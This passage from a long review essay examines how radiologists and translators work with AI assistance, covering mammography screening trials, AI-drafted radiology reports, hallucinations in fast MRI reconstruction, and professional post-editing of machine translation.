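A made-up example shows what the second mistake does. Suppose a patient has a one in five chance of having pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The shadow raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so she should put the chance of pneumonia at 50%. Now the AI reports a finding that is also four times as common in patients with the disease. If the AI detected something separate, the odds rise to 4:1, or a chance of 80%. If it was reacting to the same shadow, the chance is still about 50%,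 and a radiologist who says 80% has counted the shadow twice. An epigrapher makes the same mistake when she takes "Athenians" and "Thessalians" as support for Ithaca's guess.

Taib's mammograms show that the overlap can be large. When the readers worked alone, they wrongly recalled most of the normal mammograms that the software had marked. Both had apparently found the same healthy tissue suspicious, so their agreement was much weaker evidence of cancer than it seemed.

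Underweighting and automation bias can easily occur in the same person. A radiologist who always moves part of the way towards the AI's answer will move too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. Urging her to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, because she can't tell the two situations apart. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

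Radiologists may also be more sceptical of an AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader made the final decision after seeing a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of getting the case right were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Colleagues' opinions can also anchor a radiologist, and hospitals have had this problem for decades.

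Despite this scepticism, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%). At the threshold the researchers had set, the AI raised more false alarms than a human first reader, and the second readers did not correct enough of them to make up the difference.

### The Swedish screening trial

All these experiments took place outside ordinary care, and most included far more cancers and AI errors than a clinic would see. The best evidence from routine practice is the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared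 with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists read the image without the marks before switching them on. The radiologists always made the final decision.

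This shifted the radiologists' time toward the women most likely to have cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, about 30,500 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. They found 208 among the 2,875 women with a score of 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings over the whole trial. Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same number of false alarms.

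Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence the radiologists and designed the trial to use that influence. Radiologists who know that cancer is very rare among low-scoring mammograms should be less willing to call a woman back for a faint shadow, and they should look harder at high-scoring mammograms, where they know cancer is common. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". It is the same kind of shift in threshold as in the Karolinska study, except that here the score reflects how common cancer really is in each group.

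The radiologists often overrode the AI. The highest-scoring 1% of mammograms carried a special flag, and radiologists were instructed to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women. That rate alone shows only that the radiologists used their own judgment, but the high specificity suggests that most of their dismissals were correct.

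The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because researchers calculate it by comparing the cancers found at screening with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), a difference that could be due to chance. The other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, never. Finding a cancer two years earlier can save a life, and AI-supported screening did not find more of the lowest-grade early tumours, which are the least likely to need treatment. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

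The study also can't establish synergy, because nobody scored the AI alone. It compared two radiologists without AI against one or two radiologists with it. That is the right comparison for a screening programme, because it is the choice the programme has to make.

### Why the trial and the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the AI was wrong. In Taib's experiment, the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, the AI gave its highest score to 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening and lower scores to the other 10% to 13%. Of the software-missed cancers that Taib's readers had found unaided, they missed nearly half when using the AI. If radiologists in the trial had missed the same share of all cancers with lower scores, screening would have found about 5% fewer cancers, but it found 29% more. The harm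 that Taib measured could therefore have been present in the trial but masked by a much larger gain.

False alarms are different, since they were common in both studies. Most Swedish women with a score of 10 did not have cancer, and radiologists cleared about 85% of them. In Dratsch's experiment the first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had good reason to trust the eleventh. The Swedish radiologists saw false alarms every day, and they learned which of their suspicions were correct from tests on the women they called back. Hernström and colleagues suggest that these radiologists improved with practice. The last quarter or so of the trial supports this a little, with 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the standard group, a bigger difference than earlier. These numbers are small, and late registration of some cancers may have affected them.

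Reading the image before switching on the marks may also have helped, because the radiologist had already searched it and formed a view. But the trial changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the order, the scores, the marks or the second reader for high-risk women. Most of the radiologists also had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The trial did not test the software without these rules.

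The radiologists worked with the system for about 20 months, so its later effects remain a concern. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could itself lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist who wrote the editorial on Taib's study that Hall quotes, adds that people who are used to a good system may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the system worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of images representative of its own patients.

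## Radiologists who correct drafted reports and read reconstructed images

When an AI system provides only a mark or a risk score, the radiologist still writes the report herself. Some newer systems draft the report, and others generate part of the image she reads. Both fill in missing content, as Ithaca does for an inscription. She can check a drafted sentence against the scan, but when a network has generated part of the scan, the scan itself can mislead her.

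### How a model drafts a report

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafts X-ray reports at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 American hospitals. It is a vision-language model: one network turns images into numbers, and another turns those numbers into text. It receives the new X-ray, an earlier one for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. It writes the report piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation given the images and the words so far.

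The draft is ready in about three seconds. The radiologist can load it into her usual reporting software, compare it with the images, correct it and sign it, much as she would a trainee's draft. At Northwestern, the words radiologists added, deleted or replaced typically came to 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, though many of these changes may have been stylistic.

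A draft can include a false finding or omit a real one. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* describes a 2025 test in which the model reported a nonexistent tube. In another case, the draft noted that the patient's windpipe was pushed to the right, which a reader had overlooked.

### Corrected drafts against radiologists' own reports

In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), Tanno, Barrett and colleagues tested whether radiologists can turn such drafts into good reports. Their model, Flamingo-CXR, drafted reports on chest X-rays from a hospital in the United States and a hospital group in India. Sixteen radiologists marked the passages they disagreed with and wrote replacements, which the researchers inserted into the drafts. Other radiologists, two per case, then compared each corrected draft with the hospital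 radiologist's original report, without knowing which was which.

For the Indian X-rays, at least one of the two judges rated the corrected draft as good as the original or better in 80% of cases, compared with 63% for the uncorrected draft. For the American X-rays, the figures were 66% and 54%. The corrections improved the drafts, but if the judges had each tossed a coin, at least one would have picked the draft in 75% of cases. The American result therefore suggests that the corrected drafts were generally worse than the originals, and the Indian result is not much better than a tie.

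The comparison put the corrected drafts at a disadvantage in some ways. It included only cases in which somebody had found something to correct, and the original radiologists had also seen the patient's history and earlier scans. Some corrections were clumsy, such as replacing a sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). But the radiologists correcting the drafts had been told to look for errors, which probably made them more thorough than usual. Tanno and colleagues did not measure time or count the errors that remained after correction.

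When the draft or the original report contained a clinically significant error, the other usually did not (73% of such cases in the American set and 79% in the Indian one). This is a reason to expect synergy, since a radiologist who could combine the best of both would make fewer errors than either contained. She would have to notice where the draft is wrong and still catch what she would have seen without it.

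### Planted errors, and what happens in hospitals

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in draft reports to test how radiologists would handle them. Three readers, two of them still in training, reported on 20 chest CT scans. They edited a draft for half the scans and a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original human reports, then inserted one to three errors into half of them.

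The readers worked faster with the drafts and made slightly fewer clinically significant errors, but the counts were small, at about 8 errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 without. Roughly 15 of the drafts had at least one planted error, so the readers must have corrected a good share of the planted errors, unless many were too minor to count as clinically significant. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many the readers caught. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

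Larger studies have used real drafts. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists read with a draft to the same number read before they had the model. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, by Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals reported on 296 patients. For each patient, one radiologist used a draft and another worked without one. Hong and colleagues had five radiologists read a public set of chest X-rays with and without drafts, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*.

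| Study | Cases | Seconds per case without a draft | Seconds with a draft | Time saved | Quality of final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 20 CT scans | 573 | 435 | 24% | No significant difference in errors |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,980 X-rays with a draft | 189 | 160 | 16% | No difference in a blinded review of 800 |
| Bai and colleagues | 296 patients | 148 | 121 | 18% | Average score rose from 4.12 to 4.36 |
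| Hong's study, from Health Imaging | 758 X-rays | 34 | 20 | 42% | Higher scores, and more of certain findings detected |

Drafts save time fairly consistently, but one of Acosta's three readers took longer on average with them. The evidence that drafts don't reduce quality is weaker than it looks in the table, because the measures are not very sensitive.

At Northwestern, radiologists later added a correction to 17 of the reports written with a draft and 16 of those written without one, or about 1 report in 700. Yet radiologists in Tanno's study found a clinically significant error in 8% of the original reports on abnormal Indian X-rays. The hospitals and patients differ, but radiologists evidently correct only a small fraction of errors later, mainly those that somebody notices. The blinded review is better evidence. Its reviewers found similar rates of omissions and unnecessary content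 with and without drafts, although they all agreed on a report's accuracy only 61% of the time. Radiologists also chose whether to use a draft, so the cases weren't randomly assigned.

Bai's study comes closest to showing synergy. In 54.3% of cases, most of the expert judges preferred the report a junior radiologist wrote with the model's draft to the one written without it. They preferred the model's own draft to the unaided report in only 30.4% of cases. In the judges' opinion, the junior radiologist and the model together did better than either alone. A senior radiologist revised every report before it reached a doctor, a safeguard for patients that these figures don't reflect.

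By contrast, in a smaller study, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers diagnosed 35 chest X-rays more accurately when a model had filled in a structured report for them, but the model alone was even more accurate. This is augmentation without synergy, as in the Karolinska study of mammograms.

Radiologists may also check drafts less as they get used to them. In a second study by Hong, reading times fell by about a quarter, and Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that radiologists became more accepting of the drafts as the trial went on. They may have learned when the drafts were reliable or become less careful. Telling which happened would require wrong drafts both early and late in the trial.

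Radiologists' own impressions cannot settle whether drafts help or anchor them. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that drafts cut the time they needed for a CT scan from about 26 minutes to 13. They gave a low rating to the statement that the AI had found something they had missed, explaining that they had missed nothing in their careful first reading. But they could not know about a finding that they missed and the draft also omitted.

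Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none of them to be at low risk of bias. Few reported additions and omissions in a consistent way. Drafting does not always save time. In one brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but radiologists spent longer editing when the model drafted the concluding summary.

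### Invented findings and missing ones

A radiologist can look for a tube that a draft mentions, but if the draft leaves out a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), she will find it only by searching the image herself.

A draft may even state that the finding is absent, because radiology reports routinely list what is absent. Huang and colleagues used Northwestern's drafts to flag urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes, and the system missed nine of 33. Radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts reported no significant pneumothorax. The 33 cases came from the radiologists' final reports, so a case would have gone uncounted if the radiologist had wrongly accepted a draft's statement that there was no pneumothorax.

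The layout of a draft can make omissions harder to catch. Acosta's software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct, so a missed finding left only an unhighlighted sentence such as "No pleural effusion." Tanno and colleagues note that Flamingo-CXR's errors were often omissions, such as reporting no fluid around the lungs when there was a little.

Taib's mammography readers missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked, and radiologists may well miss findings that a draft omits. But direct comparisons are scarce, and not all of them show that people miss more omissions than additions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the published figures for medical text. In a study by Biro et al., physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Clinicians in a study by Bedi et al.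 had the source document beside them and caught 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists in a study by Shen et al. caught 61.8% on average, but those omissions were missing words that could be inferred from the rest of the report. A whole missing finding should be harder to notice, since the remaining text can still be consistent.

In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists searched reports for planted errors and judged invented findings about as likely to matter as other errors. They considered 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant, the same share as for all the errors they recorded. Invented findings made up 57% of the recorded errors and omissions 9%, but these shares depend on which errors the researchers planted, so they are not detection rates.

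Even people whose only job is to find errors miss some. In reports with five to seven planted errors, these radiologists recorded an average of 4.2. Very few of those were false alarms, since the radiologists recorded almost no errors in reports without planted ones.

Experience helps radiologists catch errors, at least those visible in the text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test by Gertz et al. on 200 reports with planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, compared with 80.0% for less senior radiologists and trainees and 82.7% for GPT-4. The figures do not separate omissions from insertions, so they cannot show whether experience protects against one more than the other. Detection rates varied much more among Shen's twelve readers, from 42% to 92%.

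### How a fast MRI scan gets its missing data

A radiologist can check a drafted report against the image, but fast MRI weakens that safeguard because the scanner collects only part of the data for the image. The scanner measures the image's spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It collects these in lines, each of which takes a fixed time, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines. A network trained on complete scans then produces the image from the lines that were collected.

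If *x* is the true image, *F* converts it into frequencies, and *M* keeps only the lines that the scanner measured, then the recorded data are, apart from noise,

*y* = *MFx*

If a pattern *h* contains only frequencies that the scanner skipped, then *MFh* = 0, so the image *x* + *h* fits the recorded data exactly as well as *x* does. The pattern might look like an extra blood vessel or cancel out most of a small lesion.

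An image with only two pixels shows the problem. It has two frequencies, the sum of the pixels and the difference between them. If the scanner measures only the sum and gets 10, the pixels could be 5 and 5, which is even tissue, or 9 and 1, which has a bright spot. A network trained mostly on even tissue will output 5 and 5, erasing the bright spot if there was one. If it was trained mostly on images with bright spots, it could add one to even tissue.

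Real scanners have several receiver coils that record the body from different positions, which recovers some of the missing information. Many networks also repeatedly check their image against the measured lines. This keeps the image consistent with the data but does not help determine which of two images is correct when both fit.

Each pixel in a reconstructed image mixes measured and predicted data, because every frequency contributes to every pixel. The image therefore cannot show a radiologist which parts were predicted, as square brackets can show which letters an editor restored. If the network has replaced pixel values of 9 and 1 with 5 and 5, the radiologist cannot recover the difference by looking more closely.

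### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenge

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, research teams competed to reconstruct brain scans from about a quarter or an eighth of the data. The organisers had deleted the rest from complete scans, so they knew what the images should look like. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years' experience ranked the best entries by how well the images showed disease, with the complete images for comparison (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*).

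Most images reconstructed from a quarter of the data were good, and the radiologists sometimes struggled to tell the top entries apart. But in one scan, two networks added a few false vessels next to an area where the magnetic field was distorted. With an eighth of the data, the networks smoothed away fine detail, including at the edge of a tumour, and several radiologists said none of the images would be acceptable.

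Some networks also turned an abnormality into something normal, such as a blood vessel or a sulcus (a groove on the brain's surface). This is probably the most dangerous kind of error, since a radiologist has no reason to investigate a normal-looking groove. Copyists make a similar error when they replace a difficult word with a familiar one.

The standard quality score, structural similarity (SSIM), did not detect these errors. SSIM equals 1 when two images are identical. It was a decent guide to overall quality, since the entry with the highest score was also the radiologists' favourite in 16 of 18 cases. But images with invented structures also scored highly, and one team lost about 0.3 points merely for making the empty air around the head black, which has no medical importance. *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction*, a review, warns that disease could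 be hiding in the last 5% of dissimilarity. SSIM is not the percentage of the image that is right, but the warning is sound because a small lesion occupies very few pixels.

Older reconstruction methods are not necessarily safer than neural networks. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* describes work by Antun et al. showing that networks can fail to reproduce small structures such as tumours, and that tiny disturbances in the data can badly distort the image. It also reports that Darestani et al. found these problems in both networks and a traditional method, but that the networks performed better. The case for using networks also rests on tests at moderate acceleration, such as an earlier study, cited by Muckley and colleagues, in which radiologists could use fourfold-accelerated knee images interchangeably with standard ones.

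### Better-looking images and diagnostic accuracy

A reconstructed image can look better and still be less useful for diagnosis than one made from the full data. *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* reports a test on 306 cases. Compared with a simple reconstruction, a network raised the similarity score from 0.68 to 0.78 with a quarter of the data and from 0.51 to 0.67 with an eighth. Diagnostic performance was still lower than with the full data. The researchers measured it with an automated cancer detector and had a radiologist check only 30 cases, so the result is weaker evidence about what radiologists would miss.

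*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, a reader study from December 2025, is more encouraging. Three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain in images from an established neural network method and a newer one that adds finer detail. With the newer method, their total false alarms fell from 332 to 244, and a combined score for detection and confidence rose from 0.797 to 0.842.

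This improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. Two readers found slightly more tumours and one found slightly fewer, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Both sets of images were made using a network, so the comparison also cannot show whether either is as good as images from a longer scan that needed no network.

### What can expose an invented structure

Software can partly check a finished image against the raw data by working out which frequencies the image implies and comparing them with the lines that the scanner measured. A mismatch reveals an error, but an image can match and still be wrong, because different images can fit the same measurements.

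New measurements are much stronger evidence. If the scanner records the skipped lines, it measures the difference between the two pixels directly. A repeat scan that skips different lines can also help, since a real lesion should appear again while an invented one may change or vanish. Either option takes back some of the time the fast scan saved, and the comparison is harder if the patient moves between scans.

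Uncertainty maps avoid the need for a second scan. A model produces several images that all fit the same measurements, and the map shows where they differ. In the two-pixel example, a good map would mark both pixels as doubtful, and the radiologist would know not to rely on them. But if the model was trained on few such lesions, all of its images may leave the lesion out. Their agreement would then be no more informative than agreement among three editors who accepted the same model's first guess.

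*Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, a review, describes "hallucination maps" that Bhadra et al. developed to study where a network's assumptions introduce false features. It attributes many false features to a mismatch between the patients or scanners in the training data and those in use. The fastMRI teams had a similar problem when they applied networks trained on one manufacturer's scanners to data from another, whose files left out some of the measurements the networks expected. Some of the resulting images were visibly distorted, so the radiologists could tell that something had gone wrong.

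## Translators who correct machine drafts

Translators can check a machine's draft against the original text, which is on the screen beside it, whereas radiologists have no complete scan to compare with a reconstructed one. A translator who reads both languages well has what she needs to find most mistakes. Experiments with translators therefore show how often experts miss plausible errors even when they could check every word.

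Translators call this work post-editing. The software shows each source sentence beside the machine's version. The translator reads both, then keeps the draft, changes part of it, or deletes it and writes her own.

A post-editor gets a single complete translation, and whatever she doesn't change stays in the final version, whereas a historian using Ithaca has to choose from a list of candidates before anything enters her text. Like a radiologist with a drafted report, the post-editor can accept a sentence by doing nothing. This takes the least effort, and the finished text doesn't show whether she compared the sentence with the source or skimmed it. Professional habits also encourage keeping the draft. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, note that trained post-editors tend to follow guidelines to make only necessary changes.

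### An early comparison with translation from scratch

Early studies disagreed about post-editing, and some found that translators finished sooner but produced worse work. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) tested it with 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. They translated 27 English sentences from Wikipedia articles on topics such as the 1896 Olympics and schizophrenia. For some sentences, chosen at random, they started with a Google Translate suggestion that they could edit or delete. For the rest, they started with an empty box. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then compared the translations of each sentence two at a time.

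In all three languages, translators were faster with suggestions and the raters preferred the edited translations, although the evidence on quality was weaker for German. Individual translators varied a lot, and six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without suggestions.

The experiment shows augmentation, but it can't show synergy because nobody rated Google's unedited suggestions. Green and colleagues considered machine translation at the time far worse than a skilled translator's work. If that was true of these sentences, the edited versions were better than what either the translators or the machine produced alone.

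When translators had a machine suggestion, they typed less. They paused less often but for longer, and spent more of their time paused. Green and colleagues describe post-editing as more passive than translating unaided, though a long pause could also mean that a translator was carefully comparing two texts.

### How much of the draft survives

The suggestions also influenced the wording. Green and colleagues counted how many characters it would take to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn Google's suggestion into each final translation. The edited translations were much closer to Google's wording than translations of the same sentences from scratch were.

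Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for more general traces of the machine draft in edited translations. Translations tend to be simpler, more conventional and more explicit than texts written directly in a language, a pattern linguists call translationese. Toral concluded that edited machine drafts show this pattern more strongly than unaided translations do. One sign of simplification is a smaller vocabulary, which researchers can measure by dividing the number of different words in a text by its total number of words.

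This narrowing may matter more in literary translation. In *Creativity in Translation*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022) had a Kurt Vonnegut story translated into Catalan and Dutch. Reviewers counted how often each translation departed from the English to solve passages that called for inventiveness, and they deducted points for errors. Translators scored highest when they worked from scratch and lower when they edited a machine draft, and the unedited machine translation scored lowest.

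An edited translation can stay close to the machine draft and still be good. Most sentences have several good translations, and a translator saves time by keeping a draft that is already one of them. The raters in the 2013 experiment preferred the edited versions even though these were closer to Google's translations. A better test of harm is whether worse drafts lead to worse final texts, which would not happen if editors kept only harmless features of the draft's style.

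In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) make that test possible. They had professional translators edit several translations of the same texts, from English into German and from Chinese into English. One translation came from the top system in the 2023 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition; one from a middling system; and one from another professional translator. Experts then marked the errors in each text, with larger penalties for serious ones. The table shows the average penalty per passage, so lower is better.

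| Starting text | German, before editing | German, after editing | English, before editing | English, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top system's draft | 3.30 | 2.98 | 2.22 | 1.87 |
| Middling system's draft | 6.45 | 3.83 | 3.98 | 2.23 |
| New human translation | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.05 | 1.91 |

Editing removed most of the difference in quality between the two machine drafts. The weaker draft was still worse after editing in both languages, so some of its faults probably survived. Even so, it scored about the same as the human translation made from scratch in German, and only slightly worse in English.

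Scoring one text at a time also can't show how similar translations are to each other. Liu and colleagues found that translations from the same draft still resembled each other after editing. That similarity hardly matters for one instruction manual, but if most translators start from drafts by the same few systems, translated writing as a whole may become more uniform.

### Errors that read well

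In 2012, a French speaker could spot some of Google's mistakes without looking at the English. One of the 27 sentences mentioned losing one's "train of thought", and Google suggested *un train de la pensée*, using the word for a railway train. A translator replaced *train* with *fil* ("thread"), the usual French image.

Newer systems make fewer mistakes of this kind. A mistake that remains may look more like this:

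- French source: *Le traitement n'a pas réduit la douleur.*
- English draft: "The treatment reduced the pain."

The draft is in good English and reports a plausible medical finding, so only the French *n'a pas* ("did not") shows that it is wrong.

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) deliberately created errors like this. They took human-edited translations, reversed some statements, swapped names (such as Pablo Picasso for a painter called Vicente Siso) and made several cruder changes. When native speakers saw the source with both versions, they preferred the unaltered one 99.8% of the time and never preferred the altered one. People can evidently recognize these errors when a correct version is next to them, but a post-editor sees only the draft, so she has to suspect a problem before she can think of an alternative.

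The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence that a better system's errors are harder to notice. In German, editing cut major errors by 41% in the middling draft but by only 4% in the top system's draft. The top draft's score still improved, so most of that gain probably came from fixing smaller faults. But the major errors that remained may instead reflect difficult passages that many translators would get wrong. The counts also combine the errors editors fixed with any new ones they introduced.

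Even so, the edited top draft had about 200 major errors, compared with 263 in the new human translation. Editors can therefore miss most of a good draft's major errors and still produce a better text than another professional writes from scratch.

### Highlighting the doubtful words

If translators overlook errors because the draft reads well, software could highlight words for them to recheck. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, half into Italian and half into Dutch. The other 18 prepared one set of highlights or rated the results.

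The researchers divided the editors into four groups, each with three translators per language and a similar mix of fast and slow workers. The first group saw no highlights. To show how useful very accurate highlights could be, the second saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The third saw highlights on words where the translation model's uncertainty was high. The fourth saw highlights from a separate model trained on human annotations to detect errors.

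The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing negation. The table shows the average number of major errors per translator in a sample of the sentences. The unedited drafts of these sentences had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

| Source of highlights | Share of text edited (Italian / Dutch) | Major errors left (Italian / Dutch) | Planted errors corrected |
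|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% / 14% | 19 / 24 | 44% |
| Earlier translators' changes | 12% / 10% | 6 / 32 | 63% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 13% / 11% | 42 / 18 | 60% |
| Trained error detector | 16% / 9% | 28 / 30 | 60% |

Without highlights, professionals corrected fewer than half of the planted errors. Nobody translated these sentences from scratch for comparison, but a professional who writes her own version would seldom swap two numbers or leave out a "not". Most of the errors they missed would therefore probably not have appeared if they had worked without a draft.

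Highlights helped translators catch more of the planted errors. However, translators who saw highlights based on the model's uncertainty still left 40% of the errors uncorrected, even though the highlights marked all 13. Only two of the six translators in that group restored the missing negation, compared with three of the six who had no highlights. Highlights may not help much with omissions, because they can only mark words that are there.

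Highlights may also make people less careful with unmarked text. The researchers added a phrase to one draft that the trained detector failed to mark. All six translators without highlights removed it, but only three of the six who used the detector did. Something similar happened when mammography software left cancers unmarked. But this is a single error, and the translators who used the detector did slightly better than the group without highlights on two wrong acronyms that it had also missed.

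The highlights had an inconsistent effect on other errors. Translations edited with highlights based on earlier translators' changes had the fewest major errors in Italian and the most in Dutch. With only three translators in each group, differences between individuals could easily explain this. Editing improved the drafts on an overall quality scale with or without highlights, and the four groups differed little.

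Translators working into Italian edited more than twice as much with highlights as without them, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may partly explain the difference, though again the groups were small.

Highlights did not consistently save time. Sarti and colleagues compared the same translators' speed with highlights and, later, without them. On medical texts, about two-thirds were slower with highlights, sometimes taking twice as long. On social media posts, the same share were faster, some up to three times faster. This may be because checking a medical term takes longer than fixing an awkward phrase.

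Most of the translators said that the highlights neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and even among translators with the most accurate highlights, most did not find them useful. The results for the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help, so a company that relied on its translators' opinions might drop a tool that was preventing some serious mistakes.

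### Does the editor still improve on the draft?

In Liu and colleagues' scores, edited drafts from the top systems were better than both the unedited drafts and the new human translations, in both languages. This is synergy, but it depends on which human translations the edited drafts are compared with. WMT already had professional translations of the same texts. The German one had an average penalty of 2.80, better than the edited draft's 2.98. The English one had a penalty of 5.63, the worst of all eleven versions in the study.

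Language models can also correct human drafts. In German, a model's corrections lowered the new human translation's penalty from 3.79 to 2.76, the best result in that language, while professional editors lowered it only to 3.53. The editors changed 35% of the paragraphs in the human translation and 68% of those in the top system's draft, although the human translation had the higher penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that human editors overlook errors in human writing because its patterns are familiar. If so, people and models are each better at correcting the other's work.

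The best system for German in that study used GPT-4, and drafts have since improved, so editors have less to fix. In *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues also compared the rankings of professional translations and unedited machine translations at WMT. A professional translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 the best system beat the professionals in all three pairs.

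In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, the same three researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, list the errors in edited and unedited translations from the 2026 competition and rank the results. Human-edited machine translations came first in four of the six language pairs that had them and second in the other two, ahead of nearly every unedited machine translation. Human translations from scratch came about 13th on average. In the only two language pairs with both, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the edited translation came first and the one from scratch came 15th.

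The edited translations may be that good. But an automatic judge may also give higher scores to text that follows the source closely, as edited drafts do, and lower scores to the freer choices of someone who translates from scratch. Kim and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because WMT had not yet released its human ratings. The result is encouraging for post-editing in the six pairs, but not conclusive.

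Editors have more to contribute when a text needs specialized knowledge. Minder and colleagues studied French drafts of English abstracts about language technology, produced by three commercial systems. A group of four translators and linguists and a group of 16 researchers in the field edited the drafts. On a scale where 100 is perfect, 24 drafts that both groups edited averaged 61.7 before editing, 77.9 after the translators and linguists edited them, and 87.2 after the researchers did.

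The researchers corrected about 72% of the errors in the drafts, while the translators corrected 54%. The researchers introduced 33 new errors and the translators introduced 26. Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of the difference in corrections, since many of the errors involved technical terms. But the researchers were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers, so they often knew the intended meaning before they read the draft.

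DeepL's drafts scored highest before editing, but edited drafts from another system, Systran, averaged 89.7, compared with 84.5 for DeepL's. Systran's drafts were more awkward in style but stayed closer to the source's meaning. Editors may have done well with them because awkward phrases are easy to spot. This evidence is only suggestive, because the annotators examined few drafts.

The language matters too. *DivEMT* (Sarti and others, 2022) found that translators generally had to edit more in languages that are less related to English or have more complex word forms. This suggests that there was more to fix in those languages, though more editing does not necessarily mean more improvement. The systems in that study are now old, and the 2026 results for edited translations cover mostly widely spoken languages, so they give little evidence of what an editor adds in a language such as Kazakh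 or Icelandic.

### Who judges the translation

How much editors seem to add also depends on how researchers measure quality. When experts marked errors, Minder and colleagues found gains of 16 points for the translators and 26 for the researchers. COMET, a widely used automatic score, rose by less than one point for either group. A company that monitored its translators with COMET might conclude they contributed almost nothing. In Sarti and colleagues' study, another automatic score likewise showed no improvement on medical texts, even though professional raters saw a large one.

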